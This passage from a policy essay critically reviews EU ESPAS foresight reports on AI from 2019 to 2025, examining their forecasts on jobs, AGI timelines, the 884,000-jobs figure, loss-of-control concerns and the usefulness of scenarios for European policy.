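Noonan and colleagues also doubt one of the main hopes of 2019, that Europe could lead by setting standards. They write that the "Brussels effect", the influence of EU rules abroad because companies want access to the EU market, may be fading. On industry, they cite a 2021 McKinsey comparison in which Europe scored 0.4 in applied AI, where 1 would put it level with the leading region.

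### The 2025 paper on AI, quantum and cybersecurity

In November 2025, the ESPAS network published *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040*, a foresight paper devoted to these three fields. It has six named authors, including Beata Kolecka, who also led the project group. Experts from the Commission, the Parliament, the Court of Auditors and outside the EU institutions took part in the project.

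ESPAS lists the EUISS only as one of the network's members and does not credit it with any of the text. Experts from the member bodies attended a workshop, but the acknowledgements do not show whether any came from the institute. A disclaimer bars attributing the paper to the EUISS or any other member. The paper is therefore evidence of how the network's thinking developed, not of the institute's view.

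The team reviewed the literature, held the workshop, interviewed senior experts and questioned AI models run by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The report does not include the questions or answers, so readers cannot judge what the models contributed. ESPAS acknowledges at the start that many of the projections cover only the next couple of years, despite the year in the title. The report offers no scenarios for the rest of the period.

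In the section on trends, ESPAS expects AI to do much more than replace routine work. It expects AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as generate content, to handle whole processes while people supervise them. It also reports that employers already offer fewer jobs in some entry-level roles.

Many of the opportunities combine the three fields. AI agents could watch computer systems for attacks and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. AI could also help networks of extremely precise quantum sensors detect small changes in the Earth's magnetic field and give earlier warning of earthquakes. ESPAS also mentions direct communication between brains, including the sharing of thoughts and emotions, citing a web post by Neuroba, a Red Cross blog post on brain interfaces in war and a journal article on trends and threats. This idea is far more speculative than automated defence against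 hackers, but ESPAS presents the two together without indicating how likely either is.

One practical risk is that officials may trust AI output that contains errors, especially if they do not understand the system's limits. Another is that it can be unclear who is responsible for a mistake when a person and an AI agent work together. Companies also know more about their models than governments do. ESPAS rejects the idea that AI will do the work while people live on a universal income and pursue creative activities. It argues that AI would eventually take over the creative activities it can automate, and that people need work for a sense of purpose. The first argument is weaker, since people can enjoy painting even if a machine paints better.

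Unlike the 2024 report, the paper makes recommendations. Those on AI include:

- **General-purpose AI:** keep trying to catch up, possibly with smaller, open models trained on limited sets of good data.
- **Money and research:** create a larger European market for risk capital, and consider a joint AI project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.
- **AI agents:** develop ways to identify agents that act as independent users of digital services.
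- **Deepfakes:** consider laws that protect a person's image and voice, drawing on Denmark and Italy.
- **Human judgement:** consider requiring interfaces that encourage critical thinking.

These proposals are more useful to officials than the questions of 2019, but they can conflict. Open models could make Europe less dependent on American companies but are also easier for criminals to adapt. ESPAS recognises the danger and asks for "appropriate safeguards" without describing any.

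### Urgency, framing and human control

The argument for acting early has changed. In 2019 Gaub warned that if Europe waited, others would set the rules. By 2025, ESPAS was warning that general-purpose AI without safeguards could have results that later regulation might not be able to reverse. It reports that some experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do any complex intellectual task a person can, within two to three years, while others expect it in a decade or later.

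The language has also become stronger, sometimes without new evidence. The later ESPAS paper opens by stating that the 2024 report found AI could be Europe's biggest technological disruptor since the Second World War. Noonan and colleagues had made a narrower claim in that report, about generative AI and the period since the founding of the EU.

The 2025 paper also describes Europe's weakness differently from Gaub's report. In the foreword to Gaub's report, Ann Mettler, who then chaired ESPAS, called Europe "still a normative superpower" that set the global standard for digital rights. The 2025 paper keeps the aim of human-centred AI but pays much more attention to chips, data centres and capital. According to ESPAS, the United States and China have close to 95% of commercially available AI computing capacity, and the EU has 12 of the world's 122 gigawatts of data centre capacity. To avoid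 dependence, the EU needs electricity, factories and a great deal of money, as well as the attractive market that it mainly needs for setting standards.

The treatment of human control has changed the most. Noonan and colleagues mention the "extreme risk" of AI "taking over" and causing catastrophes, but they give it one sentence with no endnote and do not return to it in their questions on technology. A year and a half later, ESPAS listed the loss of control in its summary as an existential risk for humanity. Its paper defines AGI and superintelligence and cites warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the *International AI Safety Report* and the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. These sources show that serious people are worried, but the paper does not explain how control would fail or estimate how likely that is.

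ESPAS links decisions to outcomes, which the 2019 report did not do. It writes that superintelligence "is not inevitable" but depends on the choices of the key players, and that countries should cooperate to explore the risks and advantages. It does not say what development the EU should oppose, what evidence should trigger a pause, or what to do if the United States and China refuse to cooperate.

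The advice to catch up may also conflict with managing AI's risks. More computing power and stronger companies could give the EU a say in how others develop AI, or they could add another competitor to the race. ESPAS notes that strong competition may lead developers to give risk management a lower priority, but it does not consider whether this would apply to the European champions it wants to create.

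## Checking the AI foresight against what happened

Gaub was the 2019 trend report's lead author and the first person to check it. Her *ESPAS Global Trends Mid-Term Report* (2021), requested by the ESPAS steering group, went back over the trends two and a half years later and described how each had changed, keeping the original horizon of 2030. She looked back because people who regularly review their old expectations become more accurate, a finding for which she cites an article by Peter Scoblic and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock.

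### Gaub's own review

Gaub acknowledges several misses. In 2019 she mentioned a growing risk of pandemics but underestimated how likely or how large one could be. She expected terrorists to use African bases to prepare attacks in Europe, but they mostly attacked within Africa. She also saw that life was moving online but didn't foresee how many people could work from home. Only 5% of EU employees did so before the pandemic.

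She now cites recent research that put the chance of another pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 at 2.5 to 3.3% a year, or 22 to 28% over ten years. A health ministry can plan with figures like these, but she offers no comparable estimate for AI.

She finds that technology advanced faster than expected and concludes that the labour market will change faster too. She cites an average jump in digitalisation of up to seven years, a 535% rise in Zoom's daily traffic in 2020, and a 20% rise in American orders for robots. These figures mostly measure how quickly people adopted existing tools. Video calls worked in 2019, but few employers were willing to rely on them. She mentions that AI was used to model the pandemic, trace contacts and diagnose the virus, but she does not measure how much more capable the systems had become. She does not return to her 2019 line about superintelligence.

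The review ends with a list of weak signals, early signs of developments that may or may not become important. The list includes Facebook's Metaverse, lab-grown meat and hydrogen aircraft, but not language models. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 had already impressed observers with its fluent text in 2020. ChatGPT came out a year after Gaub's review.

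### The 884,000 jobs

In a passage on automation, Gaub writes that technology should create more jobs than it destroys, and that Europe could gain up to 884,000 by 2030. That figure, the most reassuring in the review, doesn't belong in the passage, because her footnote cites the Joint Research Centre's *The future of jobs is green* (2021), a study of how the green transition will change work.

*Green jobs and the green transition* (Piccard and Šefčovič, 2021) attributes the extra jobs to more ambitious climate targets alone, with a 55% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030. The figure therefore doesn't measure whether automation creates more jobs than it destroys. Maroš Šefčovič was then the Commission's vice-president for foresight, and Bertrand Piccard started the Solar Impulse project, which built a solar-powered aircraft.

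The figure is at the high end even for a climate estimate. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, later modelled the main policies in the EU's climate package and projected a net gain of 204,000 jobs. It found that most projections of this kind show gains, but rarely of much more than 0.5%.

Without the green jobs, Gaub's passage contains no evidence of a net gain in jobs. Her other figures are about disruption, such as the pandemic's 25% increase in the number of people who will need to move to a new job by 2030. The 884,000 figure is a climate estimate, so it doesn't support reassurances about AI's effect on employment.

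### The dates for AI at work

Gaub's 2019 report reprinted a chart of "technology tipping points" from the World Economic Forum's 2015 report. For each tipping point, the chart gives the average of the years predicted by more than 800 technology executives and experts. It puts "AI and white-collar jobs" at 2025 and "AI and decision-making" at 2026, the same year as driverless cars. Both years have arrived, but the chart shows only these labels, so a reader cannot tell what should have happened by now.

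The threshold for white-collar jobs covered only auditing and would be met when AI conducted 30% of corporate audits. MindBridge, which sells AI software for auditors, quotes it from a book by Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder. Three quarters of respondents expected AI to reach this share by 2025. Reaching or missing it would not show how much AI had changed other office work.

MindBridge cited heavy investment in AI by the four largest accounting firms as evidence that the shift was already under way. But investment doesn't show how many audits AI conducts, and MindBridge has a product to sell, which gives it a reason to see progress. The threshold is also vague about what counts as conducting an audit. If AI picks out unusual payments and a person examines them, AI has helped with the audit but hardly conducted it. Until someone counts audits by a fixed rule, we can't tell whether the forecast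 for 2025 came true.

The 2026 date is even harder to check because "AI and decision-making" could mean anything from a program that recommends which invoices to pay first to one that runs a company. Companies were already using the simpler kind before the survey took place, but they may never let a program take full control. Gaub could have solved this by printing the threshold next to each date.

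The Forum also forecast, in clearer terms, that machines would do 47% of business tasks by 2025. According to ForkLog's *WEF*, a news report on a later edition of the Forum's jobs survey, businesses put the actual share at 34%, and the Forum conceded that its forecast would not come true.

Expectations about what AI can do have erred in the other direction. Negele and colleagues quote a 2025 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it in 2026. Gaub's 2019 sentence about machines beginning to rival human intelligence was more accurate than the 2050 assumption.

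### A worked assumptions check: will jobs change gradually?

Gaub's 2019 belief that jobs would change incrementally is well suited to the assumptions check she proposed three years later. The following check is an illustration, not the institute's work.

As Gaub worded it, the belief is hard to disprove because almost any change looks incremental from one week to the next, so testing it requires a specific rate of change. Her report's table of automation estimates includes McKinsey's figure that machines could do up to 30% of working hours by 2030, counting from 2016. At a steady rate over those 14 years, machines would take over about 2.5% of the remaining human hours each year. A testable version of the belief is therefore that employment in the jobs most exposed to AI will fall by no more than about 2.5% a year. This limit is generous, since people do not lose every hour of work that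 a machine could do.

AI capabilities have changed abruptly. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its latest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months.

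European employment data show nothing like this, though they run only to 2023. Eurofound finds that job movement between broad sectors has slowed since the global economic crisis. Professionals, whose work AI might be expected to threaten, doubled their share of employment from 11% in 1995 to 22% in 2023. Eurofound's *30 million jobs added to EU labour market over past 30 years* reports that the EU has added nearly 30 million net jobs since 1995.

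However, figures that end in 2023 cannot show a fall in 2026, and the newer evidence is thin. Cedefop (2025), the EU agency for vocational training, reports that automation is reducing routine work such as data entry and record keeping, but the passage carries a warning that an AI model generated it. Digital Watch's *AI reshapes Europe’s labour market outlook* describes slower future job growth, but also high energy costs and weak demand in manufacturing, which would reduce employment even without AI.

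The index measures how well AI completes freelance projects, while the employment figures count people in work. A freelance project starts with a brief and ends with a product, but an employee also works out what needs doing, deals with colleagues and takes responsibility for mistakes. Even on the freelance projects, the best model fell short of the professional on almost six in ten, so a client would have to check all its work. The score of 41.3% doesn't mean that the same share of freelancers, let alone office staff, has lost work, and steady employment up to 2023 doesn't show that AI can't do the work.

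As a statement about jobs, the belief is correct up to 2023, but it is not yet clear whether it holds after that. Gaub's evidence for it is now outdated, because she relied on the Forum's 2015 report, which appeared a decade before AI agents could complete even 2.5% of these projects.

Officials could set an indicator that triggers a policy review if the number of clerical workers in the EU falls by 5% or more from a year earlier, two quarters in a row, while total employment falls by less than 1%. A 5% fall is twice the gradual pace. Requiring a second quarter serves the same purpose as the second hot summer in Gaub's Normandy example, and the condition on total employment rules out most recessions.

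A fall of this size would justify investigating whether AI was responsible, but would not prove that it was, because companies also move clerical work abroad. Officials could get an earlier warning by applying the same test to clerical workers under 30, since employers often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

AI capability needs a separate indicator because it can change well before employment does. If the best score on a test like the Remote Labor Index doubles within a year, governments should stop using older automation estimates to plan retraining. The best score on that index has risen far more than that, so a review of those estimates is already due.

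### The action the 2019 report generated

Gaub asked readers not to judge the 2019 report by its accuracy. In her conclusion, she writes that its success depends on "the extent of the action it generated" and that foresight has failed altogether if it does not make decision-makers act. This standard can be easier to meet than it sounds, because the EU acts on most of the report's subjects for its own reasons, and a report that covers subjects from obesity to cyberattacks could be given some credit for almost any decision.

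The EU institutions paid attention to the report. In November 2020, the European Parliament's research service published a briefing on ESPAS and the report, in which it called the network a valuable "free space" for discussing the long term (EPRS, 2020). A briefing helps a report find readers, but it doesn't show that any of them changed a decision because of it.

A permanent foresight capacity came closest to being achieved of all the aims in Gaub's hopeful scenario. By 2021 the Commission had a vice-president responsible for foresight and published annual foresight reports, and there was also a network of national "Ministers for the Future". The *2021 Strategic Foresight Report* (2021) covers global trends, uncertainties and choices, much as the ESPAS reports do.

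Gaub writes in her review that ESPAS's work "has encouraged and been matched by" these initiatives. The timing is consistent with this, since the report came out in April 2019 and von der Leyen's Commission took office that December. But Piccard and Šefčovič credit von der Leyen with the decision and do not mention ESPAS. Gaub also warns that foresight was popular in the 1970s and 1990s but governments later discarded it, so the new posts may not be as permanent as she hoped in her scenario.

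The EU also adopted rules on AI in the AI Act of 2024. Gaub's report had raised the question of whether Europe was willing to legislate but did not propose any particular rule, so little in the Act can be traced to it. The rules may not last in their present form. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) points out that the Commission has since proposed loosening digital regulation through its "Digital Omnibus" in response to growing geopolitical competition.

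The other two aims went less well. In the scenario, the EU "at last" reaches its existing target of spending 3% of GDP on research in 2020, but in reality it missed that date. An agreement on autonomous weapons needed the consent of governments outside Europe, and none had been concluded by the end of 2025. Gaub mentions neither aim in her 2021 review, although checking them would have been a simple way to apply her own standard.

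The EU achieved two of the four aims, at least in part, but the evidence does not show that the report changed the EU's actions. Stronger evidence would be a Commission impact assessment that relied on the report, or an official's account of a decision that the report changed.

### AI as one trend or as the main story

The 2019 report covers AI as one topic among several, including ageing, migration, trade and terrorism. AI is the central topic of two more recent works on Europe's future.

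Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people on most economically useful cognitive work. They estimate when it might arrive by comparing existing forecasts and asking whether a lack of computing power, data or better algorithms would stop progress. They conclude that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe is not ready. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. They want the Commission's president to order a report on how to prepare.

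*Europe 2031*, published in June 2026, is a scenario covering the next five years. In 2027, Germany and France propose requiring European AI for critical public services. Criminals then get hold of a powerful open model, and the organisations that had already switched to European providers have weaker defences and pay ransoms. In 2029, the United States rations access to the best AI by country, halving the computing power that most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. By 2031, the United States is demanding control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the chip industry depends on, and Europe has to choose between American protection, China and isolation.

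This kind of story connects decisions with results better than Gaub's bleak scenario does. A minister who wants European-only AI has to explain how public services would defend themselves with models that are behind the best available. The recommendations also involve real choices, such as working with American companies to build data centres in Europe, and concentrating on robotics because Europe is unlikely to catch up in language models.

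Like the longer "What if...?" chapters, the story is also weakened by its reliance on a long chain of events, including an invented attack that makes European-only rules backfire. Much of the advice depends on AI continuing to improve quickly. If progress slowed, Europe might have spent heavily on data centres it did not need, although retraining workers would still be useful.

A broad trend report is useful because the next shock may come from outside AI. A team that studied only AI in 2019 would have had no reason to think about a pandemic, yet the pandemic pushed European work online. AI's effects also depend on other trends such as ageing, since a country with too few workers may welcome automation that would cause unemployment elsewhere. The drawback is that AI gets only a few pages, which is how such a large claim about superintelligence could appear without an explanation.

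Gaub's 2019 warning that catastrophic news discourages action applies to *Europe 2031*. *Europe 2031* ends its recommendations with a call for a positive vision of AI, because a story about what Europe stands to lose will not win enough support for reform, but it does not attempt such a vision itself.

For a narrower question such as retraining, a small set of scenarios is a useful middle way. A World Economic Forum paper from January 2026 sets out four futures for jobs in 2030, which differ in how much AI progresses and how well workers are prepared for it. UK Malayalee's *Global economy faces uncertainty in 2026 as AI reshapes jobs worldwide* (2026) reports that 54% of the executives surveyed expected AI to eliminate existing jobs. A labour ministry can check whether its training plan would work in more than one of the four futures.

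Research on whether scenarios improve policy is less developed than the case for using them. Ojanen and colleagues explain that governments want foresight for AI because a technology's risks are hard to predict before people use it widely, and the technology is hard to regulate once they do. Citing the OECD, they add that the use of foresight in technology policy remains "piecemeal".

Their own study used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements among experts. In mid-2024 they questioned 29 specialists on European AI policy. The experts thought the policies they found most desirable, such as giving citizens a greater say, were less likely to happen. Readers of a hopeful scenario can miss this gap. The experts also agreed that whether AI rules hold up over time will depend more on enforcement than on their scope or technical details.

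The survey included very few people from industry, and it records opinions about policy. To find out whether scenarios lead to better decisions, researchers would have to compare officials who used them with similar officials who did not. The research Gaub cites on reviewing past expectations is about accuracy, so it supports regular reviews like hers more than it supports writing scenarios.
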